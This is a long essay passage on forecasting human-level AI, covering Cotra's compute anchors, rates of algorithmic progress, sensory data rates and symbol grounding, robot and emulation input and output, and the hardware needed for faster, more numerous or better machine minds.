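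GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor is 10¹¹ times higher. Growth of 3.6 times a year would close that gap in 20 years, by 2040, and growth of 10.7 times a year would close it in 11. Cotra's date was later than 2040 because she expected growth to slow down. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the median date was 2030.

In Crox's figures, algorithms improved much faster from 2020 to 2025 than Cotra had assumed, although AI still did only a small part of the research. This suggests that leaving out AI's contribution to AI research was not the main reason her date was late. The defender of the method who replied to Yudkowsky in 2025 argues that it was. Davidson's addition of that contribution may matter more for the years after 2025.

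### How fast algorithms improve

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much computation successive image-recognition networks needed to match the winner of the 2012 contest. By 2019 that amount had fallen by a factor of 44. Katja Grace's 2013 survey of six fields suggests similar or slower progress. Cotra adjusted these rates downwards because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody can yet measure progress towards transformative AI.

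Later estimates for AI give a faster rate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI published one for image recognition in 2022, and *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, gives one for language.

| Estimate | Computation required halves every | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Grace, six fields | 13 to 36 months | 1.3 to 1.9 times |
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 16 months | 1.7 times |
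| Cotra's assumption | 24 to 42 months | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
| Epoch AI, images | 9 months | 2.5 times |
| Ho and colleagues, language | 8 months (5 to 14) | 2.8 times (1.8 to 5.3) |

Alexander explains the difference by arguing that the 2012 contest had become an easy task, on which researchers had already found most of the savings, and that progress is faster on hard tasks, where more is left to improve. If he is right, Cotra adjusted her figure in the wrong direction.

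The range of algorithmic progress for language alone shifts the date by about five years. If computation keeps growing by a factor of 3.6 a year, the medium-horizon anchor comes within reach in about 2034 if algorithms improve by a factor of 1.8 a year, and in about 2029 if they improve by a factor of 5.3. Both dates assume that improvements in predicting text are equally useful for everything else a human-level machine has to do.

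Multiplying the two growth rates also treats them as independent, which they probably aren't. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations on small networks. These tests could account for less than a hundredfold gain from 2012 to 2023, whereas an earlier estimate had put the total at 22,000-fold. Most of the rest came from replacing an older kind of network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation, so much of what forecasters count as algorithmic progress may depend on having bigger computers.

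Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the similar idea that spending on computation also produces better algorithms. They combine it with the steady growth of both computation and AI performance from 2019 to 2025, and derive that the two must grow in proportion. A slowdown in computation would then delay human-level machines by more than the loss of hardware alone would, because it would also slow the discovery of better algorithms. Crox's date of 2030 assumes that companies can keep enlarging their training runs at roughly the recent rate.

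### Whether the method deserves credit

Alexander judges Cotra's work favourably overall. He says she was right that more computation would drive progress and that effective compute was a useful way to measure it. Correcting one input would have brought her date close to current forecasts. Her strange-looking anchors hardly mattered, since the extreme ones roughly cancel out and the medium-horizon anchor alone gives almost the same date. He concedes that this may have been luck. He also says Yudkowsky was right that dates in the 2050s were too late, although the new kind of AI that Yudkowsky thought might bring them forward had not appeared.

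Some readers on the discussion forum LessWrong disagreed, arguing that multiplying rough guesses works only if each guess is fairly good. If five independent guesses are each typically off by a factor of two, the product is typically off by a factor of about five. If each is off by a factor of 100, the product is off by a factor of about 30,000. The critics also thought that people should have distrusted the reasoning behind an estimate based on nematode brains, even if another estimate happened to balance it out.

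They also disputed Alexander's claim that nothing fundamental had changed. Since 2024 companies have improved their systems by letting them reason for longer before they answer, which uses more computation each time the system runs. Cotra's formula covers only training. One reply was that longer reasoning produced a large one-off gain but soon becomes expensive, so training still determines most of the long-term trend.

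Changing the inputs after the fact is also weaker evidence than a successful forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, recalls adjusting Cotra's spreadsheet to his own views at the time and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky answered that if the same spreadsheet can give either 2030 or 2050, the date comes from the intuitions of the person choosing the inputs. Kokotajlo accepts that intuitions play a central part, but says that working through the calculation changed his. People have since measured the growth rates, but the training requirement still depends on intuition. Crox's result agrees with other forecasts made in the 2020s, but nobody can check the training requirement behind it until such a machine exists.

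### What the largest training runs show

Companies rarely publish how much computation they use, so outsiders estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the training run. The largest known runs have used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. That equals 500 human lifetimes at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Cotra had allowed for nearly eight times as much, since at the price she assumed in 2022, a $1 billion run in 2025 would have used 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

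Her anchors assume the algorithms of 2020, so a fair comparison has to include the improvements since then. After five years of threefold annual gains, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with the 2020 algorithms. That is ten times the lifetime anchor's adjusted median and about a hundredth of the short-horizon anchor's.

AI systems are now far more capable than those of 2020. METR, which tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that each one can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tests are unreliable beyond that. The tasks are mostly well-defined software work, and a worker who failed half the time would not be much use without supervision. No AI system has come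 close to raising economic growth to 30% a year.

The lifetime anchor has lost most of its plausibility. Cotra argued against totals that companies could already afford, starting from 10²³ FLOP. Her argument now applies to amounts about a million times larger, after accounting for better algorithms. The anchor keeps some probability because she allowed for totals well above the median and companies may not yet have made full use of their newest systems.

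The evidence on the short-horizon anchor is more encouraging than Alexander suggests. Cotra's horizon is how long the trainer waits for feedback. Language models get most of their training from predicting the next word, which has about the shortest horizon possible, yet they can do work that takes a person many hours. Skills learned over short horizons evidently do carry over to longer tasks, as Cotra thought they might, although companies have also added training on longer problems, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from prediction alone. Alexander thinks METR's results rule the anchor out, because systems can already do tasks that take a person seconds and are still not transformative. But METR's horizon is a different quantity, the length of the tasks a finished system can do.

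Researchers have not found a network as compact as the genome. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, hundreds of times the number of bytes in the genome. The success of short-horizon training fits better with Cotra's other reading of the anchor, that only a small part of what a network learns needs long horizons.

Nobody has yet tested the anchors that require more computation. Alexander cites a guess by the AI Futures group that systems will need to handle tasks lasting a few weeks to a few months before they can greatly speed up AI research. If learning to do this takes feedback over similar periods, the computation required lies between the medium-horizon and long-horizon anchors. We should be able to test the short-horizon anchor much sooner, because at the growth rate Crox measured, the largest training run will reach the equivalent of 10³¹ FLOP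 in about 2027.

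## What inputs and outputs a machine intelligence needs

Whether engineers copy the software from a brain or train it, the machine needs ways to receive information and to act. In 2000 Bostrom called this part trivial because cameras, speakers and robotic arms already existed. In reply, Ellen Jenkins called this his "by far most astounding claim". She thought he was equating signal processing with human experience, which also includes culture, social life and the effect of emotion on what people perceive and think.

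### The argument from sensory deficits

Bostrom denied equating the two. He granted that people's senses are much richer than anything computers had, but pointed out that people with severe sensory or motor deficits can still develop normal minds, with far less input than a computer can get from high-resolution video, stereo sound and infrared sensors. On emotion, he replied that a machine built on the brain's principles would process emotions as far as this helped it to function at a human level, which makes emotion part of the software.

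Real cases support him. Marie Heurtin, deaf and blind from birth, had almost no language until French nuns began teaching her in 1895, when she was about ten. She learned signs by touch, and later to read Braille. A skilled deafblind person can follow roughly five letters a second spelled into the hand. At one bit per letter, four hours a day at that rate for ten years comes to 2.6 × 10⁸ bits, or 33 megabytes. Movement does not seem essential either. Many children with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease of the nerves that control muscles, never walk, yet usually develop normal intelligence.

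But Heurtin still had touch, so she could handle objects and explore a room. She also had a brain shaped by evolution and a teacher who worked with her every day. Helen Keller, the best-known deafblind writer, had nineteen months of sight and hearing before she lost both to an illness. Limited sensory input is evidently enough for a human brain with a good teacher, but an artificial network starts training with mostly random numbers, so it may need far more.

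Children with the opposite problem provide evidence for Jenkins. In Romanian orphanages around 2000, many children had working eyes and ears but got little attention from adults. Charles Nelson and colleagues placed a randomly chosen half of 136 such children with foster families. At four and a half, the average IQ was 73 for the children assigned to stay, 81 for the fostered children, and 109 for local children who had always lived with their families. Poor health may explain part of the gap with the local children, but not the difference between the two randomly chosen groups.

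Jenkins was therefore right that good sensors don't guarantee a normal mind. A machine would also need the right experience, and providing that is part of training. But it wouldn't need a special device to receive culture and affection, since these reach a child through ordinary senses.

### How much information enters and leaves a person

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, used bits to compare what people's senses take in with what people do. An expert typist writes 120 words a minute, which gives

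2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

A character of English text carries only about one bit because English is predictable. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when they type random characters.

The limit doesn't seem to come from how fast people can move their fingers, since rates are similarly low when they only have to memorise something. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's Cube before solving it with their eyes covered. Identifying one arrangement of the cube takes 65 bits, and a record holder memorised it in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits a second. A memory champion learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards at 18 bits a second. Other results in Zheng and Meister's survey range from 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so their overall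 figure of 10 is rough.

The senses take in far more. Each of the eye's six million cones, the cells that detect colour, can transmit about 270 bits a second. Together they can transmit 1.6 × 10⁹ bits a second, over a hundred million times the typist's output. If each of the optic nerve's million fibres carried 50 spikes a second, at 2 bits per spike, the nerve would transmit 10⁸ bits a second. Bostrom used the same figure for all the human senses together in his 2003 paper on whether we live in a computer simulation.

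The optic nerve probably carries about a tenth of Zheng and Meister's figure. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006), Koch, McLean and colleagues showed videos of natural movement to guinea pig retinas and recorded the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. The cells averaged between 3 and 8 spikes a second, depending on their type, and transmitted 6 to 13 bits a second. The guinea pig's 100,000 optic nerve fibres together carry about 875,000 bits a second, so a human nerve, with ten times as many fibres, would carry roughly 9 million. Zheng and Meister assumed unusually strong stimulation, much as early estimates of the brain's computation were based on neurons always firing near their maximum rate. Even 9 million may be too high, because Koch and colleagues counted each cell's information separately, although neighbouring cells send some of the same information.

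*The restless brain*, a review of the brain's internal activity, also gives estimates for later stages of vision. The table shows the total for each rate over 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, and compares it with a text collection of 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used to train Llama 3. A token is a word or part of a word. At two bytes each, 15 trillion tokens take up 2.4 × 10¹⁴ bits.

| Where the information is measured | Bits per second | Bits in 10⁹ seconds | Compared with the text |
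|---|---|---|---|
| Light reaching the retina (*The restless brain*) | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁹ | 40,000 times more |
| Cones of one eye (Zheng and Meister) | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 7,000 times more |
| Optic nerve, maximum (Zheng and Meister) | 10⁸ | 10¹⁷ | 400 times more |
| Optic nerve, natural scenes (Koch and colleagues) | 9 × 10⁶ | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 40 times more |
| Leaving the retina (*The restless brain*) | 10⁶ | 10¹⁵ | 4 times more |
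| Reaching the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10⁴ | 10¹³ | 24 times less |
| Conscious sight (*The restless brain*) | 100 or less | 10¹¹ or less | at least 2,400 times less |
| Behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | 10¹⁰ | 24,000 times less |

Language models have been trained on far less data than a person takes in if the person's intake is measured at the eye, but on far more if it is measured from behaviour.

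Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2024 that text isn't enough, using an estimate of the data a child receives through the optic nerves. He assumed that each of the child's two million optic fibres carries 10 bytes a second. At that rate, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received about 10¹⁵ bytes, 50 times his estimate of the text used to train the largest language models. In later talks he assumed 1 byte a second per fibre, close to what Koch and colleagues measured, and raised his estimate for text, which made the two amounts nearly equal.

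Equal amounts of data aren't always equally useful. Much of the raw signal from the eye is repetition, since most of a scene stays the same between moments. Streaming services can compress high-definition video from about 1.5 billion bits a second to 5 million with little visible loss. Text also contains conclusions people have already drawn from what they saw. At one bit per character and four characters per token, 15 trillion tokens contain 6 × 10¹³ bits, as much as 6,000 people would produce if they typed at expert speed for 32 years without a break.

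### What ten bits a second leaves out

The behavioural rate counts only choices that affect the result of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that it counts which key a person presses but not how hard. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. The rate may also vary. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (Lam and Zénon, 2021) separated the predictable part of people's movements from their corrections of errors, and found that the corrections carried more information when the task was harder.

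Learning depends on how much input per second changes the brain, including in ways that people can't report. Zheng and Meister argue that this rate is also low. A person who absorbed 10 bits a second for a hundred years without sleeping would collect 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just under 4 gigabytes (GB). The genome adds at most 0.8 GB. They estimate that the brain's synapses could store 50 terabytes, about 10,000 times as much as these two sources provide.

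They acknowledge that people might absorb more unconsciously, but argue that the known cases involve very little information. In one experiment, the visual cortex of kittens raised among vertical stripes partly reorganised. The kittens saw lines within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, and learning that restriction takes only log₂(180 ÷ 40), or about 2 bits.

This example doesn't settle the matter, because it measures only one fact about the kittens' surroundings. Artificial networks can learn by predicting hidden parts of pictures, which lets them adjust to a huge number of details without anyone labelling or describing them. Brains may learn in a similar way. If they do, the unused capacity in the synapses could be much smaller than Zheng and Meister think. Nobody has measured how much a brain learns this way, so counting bits can't show whether rich senses are necessary.

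### Grounding and the case for a body

The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave a different argument for senses in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition would lead to more symbols the learner didn't understand. He concluded that a learner must connect some words to things through the ability to recognise those things with the senses.

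Only some words need to be linked directly to sensory experience. Harnad pointed out that someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description. In 2016 he and his colleagues analysed several dictionaries and found that about 1% of the words were enough to define all the others, directly or through further definitions. For a dictionary of 50,000 words, that is about 500 words.

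Reasoning doesn't have to be built on physical skills. Companies have made machines that write essays and prove theorems without first giving them a cat's ability to perceive and move. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recommended starting with those abilities. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he argued that evolution spent most of its time producing animals that could perceive and move, and that reasoning came fairly easily afterwards, so engineers should build simple robots that cope with the real world and add to them gradually. One of his laboratory's robots, Herbert, wandered through offices collecting drink cans. Brooks was right that perception and movement are hard.

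The best-known experiment suggesting that perception depends on an active body also used kittens. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein linked pairs of kittens so that one walked around while the other rode in a small basket and saw nearly the same things. The passengers later failed tests of depth perception that the walkers passed, but they recovered within days once they could move freely. A machine that must judge distances for its own arm may likewise need practice with the arm, but it doesn't follow that a machine needs an arm to do mathematics.

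### What models learn without a body

Language models trained only on text are close to the dictionary case in Harnad's thought experiment. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that they could estimate the latitude and longitude of places from the numbers inside Llama 2 as it processed the places' names. The model was never shown a map, but what people write about places contains enough information to reconstruct much of one.

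Training on text alone leaves gaps. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared language models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's. The models matched people well on abstract qualities, less well on how much a word involves the senses, and worst on how much it involves parts of the body. Models also trained on images came closer to people on the visual ratings. A text-trained model also relies on the experience of writers who had bodies, as a defender of embodiment could point out, but a machine can keep relying on it. For the estimate, it doesn't matter who had the experience, as long as enough of it is available in a form the machine can use.

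*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much grounding a network can get from one child's experience. The data came from 61 hours of video, recorded by a camera that a child wore on his head at various times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of his waking hours and provided 600,000 images and 37,500 transcribed utterances. One network turned images into lists of numbers and another did the same for utterances. The networks were trained, without labels showing which object a word referred to, to produce similar lists when an image and an utterance occurred together and different lists when they didn't.

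The researchers then gave the system a word and four pictures, and asked which picture matched. Random guessing would score 25%. They ran the same tests on a copy trained with the images and utterances shuffled, and on CLIP, a system trained on 400 million captioned images from the web.

| System | 22 words, pictures from the child's videos | 64 words, unfamiliar pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the child's videos | 61.6% | 34.7% |
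| Trained on shuffled videos | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| CLIP | 66.7% | 99.4% |

On pictures from the child's surroundings, the system trained on 61 hours of video did almost as well as one trained on 400 million images. Comparison with the shuffled version shows that the system learned from words and sights occurring together. But it did poorly with objects on a plain white background, and it confused "hand" with "sand" because adults mostly mentioned the child's hands when he was playing in sand.

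Brenden Lake, who led the research, told Scientific American that today's models could generalise in a meaningful way from less input than they get. The experiment supports this for a few dozen everyday nouns, but it can't show how the method would do on verbs, beliefs or intentions, partly because the system learned from still images. Vong and colleagues also acknowledge that the child helped. By choosing where to look and what to pick up, he had already selected much of the useful data. A passive machine with a randomly placed camera might learn less from 61 hours.

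These results make Harnad's problem look manageable. If a few hundred grounded words can support a whole dictionary, and a network can begin to ground words from a small sample of one child's experience, cameras should be enough for grounding words. The stronger claim that a machine must have a body to think now has little support, although bodies may still be the best source of data about physical skills.

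### Input and output for doing a job

A machine that has finished learning may need much less input and output than one that is still learning. At 10 bits a second, everything a person types or says in a working year of 2,000 hours comes to 7.2 × 10⁷ bits, or 9 megabytes. Any internet connection can carry that. Reading documents and watching a screen take more, but the information on a screen is already digital.

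OSWorld, a test that Tianbao Xie and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures how well AI systems use these channels. It contains 369 tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a program's settings. The system can view screenshots and respond with mouse movements and keystrokes. Students who were new to the software completed about 72% of the tasks, and the best AI system in the original study completed 12%. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 on a corrected version. The screen, mouse and keyboard were the same throughout, so better software accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Completing these short tasks is still far from doing an office job, but the remaining gap is unlikely to be due to the input and output devices.

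Forecasters can test whether a robot's hardware is good enough for physical work, separately from its intelligence, by having a person control it. Surgeons have performed millions of operations by looking through a camera and moving robotic instruments, mostly with no sense of touch. In 2024 researchers at Stanford built Mobile ALOHA, a two-armed robot on wheels that cost about $32,000. With a person moving its arms, it could cook, clean and put away dishes. After about 50 demonstrations of each task, it could do several of them by itself, with success rates of up to 90%. The cameras and arms Bostrom describes are therefore good enough for a lot of skilled work when a person controls them.

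Robots that control themselves have improved as well. The company Physical Intelligence reported in November 2025 that its robot had made espresso drinks for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. In January 2026 another company, Figure, showed a humanoid robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in about four minutes without help. These are the companies' own demonstrations of a few tasks, so they are weak evidence of how often the robots would fail in an ordinary house.

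Robot hands are still a limitation. A human hand has about 17,000 nerve fibres for touch, and people whose fingertips are numb take several times as long to strike a match. Figure put cameras in its newer robot's palms and pressure sensors in its fingertips, which suggests that existing cameras and arms were not enough. Robots also have much less data to learn from. People have written down trillions of words, but hardly anybody has recorded the forces their fingers apply when they tie a knot or peel an egg. Robotics companies have to collect such data by operating robots or filming people at work, so for physical skills, training data is scarcer than the sensory input needed to do the job.

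### A body for an emulated brain

An emulated brain needs a different kind of input, because its neurons respond to spikes from particular nerve fibres. Zanichelli and colleagues say that researchers have to translate light, sound, and body signals such as hormones into forms the model can use, and its activity back into speech or movement. They leave open whether an emulation must include the entire body and nervous system. Some models of the worm *C. elegans* already control a simulated body, but researchers don't yet routinely connect brain models to bodies and surroundings.

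The amount of data is small. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres, and even if the rest of the body supplied several million more at 10 bits a second each, the total would be under 10⁸ bits a second. It is harder to know which fibre should fire and when, as attempts to restore sight show. Engineers have implanted electrodes in the eyes of blind people and used camera video to stimulate the cells that feed the optic nerve, but Zheng and Meister report that after decades of work all the patients remained legally blind. An emulation has one advantage, because a program can set the activity of every fibre exactly, whereas an electrode disturbs many cells at once.

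Hearing gives more reason for optimism. A cochlear implant replaces the ear's roughly 3,500 inner hair cells with about 20 electrodes, yet many users can follow a telephone conversation after months of practice because their brains adapt to the very crude signal. An emulation might adapt too, but only if it includes the lasting changes in synapses that current hardware estimates leave out.

The rest of the body may matter less for thought than for staying alive. People whose spinal cord is severed high in the neck lose nearly all sensation and movement below the injury, yet they can still think, remember and hold a conversation. Their brains still receive hormones through the blood and signals from the heart and gut through the vagus nerve. A simulated body would probably have to supply at least rough versions of these, since hormones affect sleep, hunger, stress and mood. Describing 100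 hormone levels once a second, at 10 bits each, takes only 1,000 bits a second, but researchers would still have to work out how each hormone affects each type of neuron.

### How much was trivial in 2000

Bostrom was right in 2000 about input and output for a machine that works through a computer. Screens, keyboards, cameras and networks already existed, and later progress has depended almost entirely on the programs that use them. He was also roughly right about access to text. In 2000 Google had about 560 million web pages in its full index. If the average page held 500 tokens, that was 2.8 × 10¹¹ tokens, close to the 300 billion on which OpenAI trained GPT-3 twenty years later. But it was only about a fiftieth of Llama 3's training text, so the equipment existed before the web had enough text for a model like that.

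Skilled robotic hands did not exist in 2000, and engineers are still improving them. Their absence would delay a machine that had to do all human work, but not one that only had to match a human mind, since a person with paralysed hands can still be a brilliant engineer. The inputs for an emulation were the hardest to build, because they require the same missing knowledge of neurons as the emulation itself. A forecaster can therefore treat I/O as available for a trained machine that works at a screen, but should count an emulation's inputs as part of the neuroscience still to be done.

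## Requirements for going beyond the human level

A forecaster who has estimated what a human-level machine needs can extend the estimate to a faster machine, to more copies of it, or to a machine that thinks better. The figure for one brain gives a rough estimate of the hardware needed for extra speed or extra copies, but not for better thinking, because nobody knows what a better mind would compute.

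### Speed

In 2000 Bostrom argued that machines would surpass human intelligence soon after matching it. If computing speed doubles every two years, it increases 128-fold in fourteen years. Machines that had matched people at the start of that period could then think more than a hundred times as fast as people, doing a year's human thinking in about three days. He expected better software to shorten the fourteen years.

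This argument works only if a single mind can use all the extra computing power. Supercomputers gain speed mostly by adding processors, which have to exchange results quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues cite estimates that links between chips get 1.4 times faster every two years, which is a factor of about 10 over fourteen years, not 128. The Fudan brain simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed. If it sped up only as fast as the links, it would run at less than a tenth of normal speed after fourteen years.

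The speed of light sets a limit that engineers can't remove. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, compares the time a signal takes to cross a system with the time the system takes for one step:

S = length ÷ (signal speed × time per step).

A brain is about 0.1 metres long and its signals travel at about 100 metres per second, so a signal crosses it in about a millisecond. A neuron's step also takes about a millisecond, so S, the ratio of the first time to the second, is about 1. In a system with a much larger S, each part waits many steps for information from the others. A human mind acts as a whole over a few tenths of a second. Sandberg calculates that a machine thinking at this pace could be up to 30,000 kilometres across, the distance light travels in a tenth of a second, without delays slowing it down.

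At 128 times human speed, the speed of light limits a mind to a size of about 230 kilometres, or 2.3 kilometres if distant parts have to exchange signals as often as neurons do, once per millisecond of human time. The speed of light therefore allows Bostrom's factor of 128 in a single large building. A mind a million times faster than a person would have to fit within 30 metres, or 30 centimetres by the stricter standard.

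Sandberg points out that people already cope with internal delays by dividing up the work. Low-level systems in the brain control quick movements, and the slower conscious mind becomes aware of them a fraction of a second later. A large machine could be organised the same way, with parts that react quickly even though the machine as a whole is slow.

Many tasks also include steps that faster thinking can't shorten. Suppose a chemist's project takes 100 days, 90 of them spent thinking and 10 waiting for reactions to finish. A mind 128 times as fast needs less than a day for the thinking but still waits 10 days, so it finishes the project only about nine times as fast. In mathematics, where there is little to wait for, the speedup could be close to 128 times.

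### Number

Copying a program costs almost nothing, so once one human-level machine exists, the number of copies depends mainly on the hardware available to run them. Bostrom noted in 1998 that skills can be copied too. If one machine becomes an expert in a field, its owners can copy the strengths of its learned connections to another machine, which then has the same expertise without training.

SpaceX's Colossus 2, a data center in Tennessee, shows how many human-equivalents a large cluster could run. Epoch AI measures such sites in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one H100 chip, about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million of these in 2026, or 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in total. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still described it as the world's largest.

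The computing equipment at the second-largest AI data center can draw 946 megawatts, slightly less than at the largest, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). About 47 million human brains would use the same amount of power, at 20 watts each.

| FLOP/s needed per brain | Human-equivalents in Colossus 2 | Power for each | Compared with a brain |
|---|---|---|---|
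| 10¹⁵ | 1.4 million | 680 watts | 34 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 14,000 | 68 kilowatts | 3,400 times |
| 10²¹ | 1.4 | 680 megawatts | 34 million times |

The power figures are approximate. Cooling and other overheads add 20% to 50%, but Epoch AI finds that data centers use only 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, so the two corrections roughly cancel. The machine is far less efficient than a brain, but its electricity is fairly cheap. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for one human-equivalent costs about 7 cents an hour in the first row and $7 in the second.

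The table counts only arithmetic, not memory. If Colossus 2 has as much memory per H100-equivalent as an H100 does, it has about 112,000 terabytes (TB). An emulation with one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses takes up 100 TB, so the cluster could hold only about 1,100 different emulated people. Copies of a trained network need much less memory, because a chip can read the network's parameters once and use them for many copies at the same time. Each copy still needs some memory for its own task, and if the copies learn different things, their parameters diverge and the saving shrinks.

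In January 2026 the world's AI chips totalled more than 15 million H100-equivalents (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). That would match the computing power of 15 million people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, or 150,000 at 10¹⁷. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, a site a hundred times as powerful as Colossus 2 would exist in about four years. It would need about 95 gigawatts at today's efficiency, so chips would have to become much more efficient for the trend to last that long.

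A million copies of a human-level program may not equal one superior mind. They would be most useful for work that divides into separate pieces, such as testing thousands of chip designs. On a problem that needs one unusual idea, they might all fail in the same way because they have the same limitations. Human groups have a similar weakness, but their members at least differ in education and experience.

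### Quality

Ten times the compute of a human brain is enough to run ten people, one person at ten times the speed, or a brain ten times the size. There is no measurement of how much compute a mind would need to have better ideas than a human.

A better mind might not need more hardware. AlphaGo Zero beat an earlier version of AlphaGo using a twelfth as many chips. Whales have larger cortices than people but are not better thinkers, and Albert Einstein's brain weighed 1,230 grams, somewhat less than the average man's.

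The main argument that much better minds are possible is that the human brain evolved under limits of anatomy, diet and chemistry that do not apply to a machine in a warehouse. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its energy at rest, and our ancestors had to find the food to supply it. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, and their signals travel at a small fraction of the speed of light.

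Bostrom noted that our ancestors pulled ahead of other apes in a relatively short time, and inferred that the important differences between our brains and theirs are probably few and simple. If so, a few more simple changes might produce a similar gain in intelligence.

Both arguments make better minds plausible without showing how to design one or how much computation it would take. Both are also weakened by uncertainty about why human brains stopped growing. Larger brains may have needed too much food and made childbirth too dangerous, or they may have brought little benefit. If the benefit was already small, removing the constraints wouldn't help much. We can't tell from the size of the brain which explanation is right.

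A working brain emulation would let researchers test directly how much computation a better-than-human mind takes. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom suggested that people might improve the architecture of an emulated brain until it was better than a human mind as well as faster. Researchers could change one feature at a time and see whether the emulation solved harder problems. They could do this only after building a human-level emulation.

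### Diminishing returns

Bostrom also considered whether machines would speed up their own improvement. A machine that is better than people at designing machines could build a still better one in less time, and so on. But he also pointed out that AI research may get harder once people or machines have made the easiest improvements. He saw no clear way to predict which would happen.

The outcome depends on whether researchers speed up faster than their problems get harder. Suppose each generation of machines does research twice as fast as the one before, and the first takes two years to design its successor.

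| Work needed for each generation, compared with the one before | Time for five generations |
|---|---|
| The same | 3.9 years |
| Twice as much | 10 years |
| Three times as much | 26 years |

If the amount of work per generation stays the same, every later generation arrives before the end of the fourth year, unless something else causes a delay, such as building a chip factory. If the work doubles with each generation, a new one arrives every two years, because the extra speed offsets the extra work. If the work triples with each generation, progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting faster.

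The history of chips shows that diminishing returns don't always stop progress. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up with Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Companies hired them, and progress continued. Human-level machines could supply extra researchers much more cheaply, since each would be a copy. But the engineers who improved chips knew what they were trying to increase. Nobody has a similar record for improvements in general intelligence, so the ratio in the table is unknown.

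Bostrom predicted "with great confidence" that machines vastly more capable than people would follow human-level ones. His case is strongest for making machines faster and more numerous, which mostly requires more of the hardware that people already make. Diminishing returns are a more serious obstacle to improving the quality of their intelligence.

### Physical limits on computing power

*Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) gives figures for future computers that are much larger than anything a human-level machine needs. The smallest comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, who designed a computer the size of a sugar cube that would perform 10²¹ instructions per second. Its logic would be mechanical, with tiny diamond-like rods that slide and block one another, switching in about a billionth of a second. The computer's speed would be close to that of Colossus 2, though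 one instruction is only roughly equivalent to one FLOP.

The sugar cube's size excludes cooling and the power supply. Drexler estimated that such machines could perform 10¹⁶ instructions per joule, so the cube would use 100 kilowatts, as much as several dozen homes. Pumps would have to carry that heat out of one cubic centimetre. His calculations use known physics, but nobody can yet build the parts.

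Bostrom also cites an estimate of 10⁴² operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet, enough for 10²⁵ brains at 10¹⁷ each. He attributes the estimate to Bradbury's *Matrioshka Brains* (1999), a manuscript about computers that surround a star and run on its light. At Drexler's 10¹⁶ instructions per joule, 10⁴² per second takes 10²⁶ watts, a quarter of the Sun's output. A solid ball the size of Jupiter that gave off this much heat would have a surface temperature of about 13,000 degrees, more than twice the Sun's. The computer's material would therefore have to be spread over a much larger area than a planet's surface.

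A higher limit comes from quantum mechanics. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, considered a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. A system with energy E can perform at most

2E ÷ πħ operations per second,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. By Einstein's formula E = mc², one kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Lloyd also calculated that the machine could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

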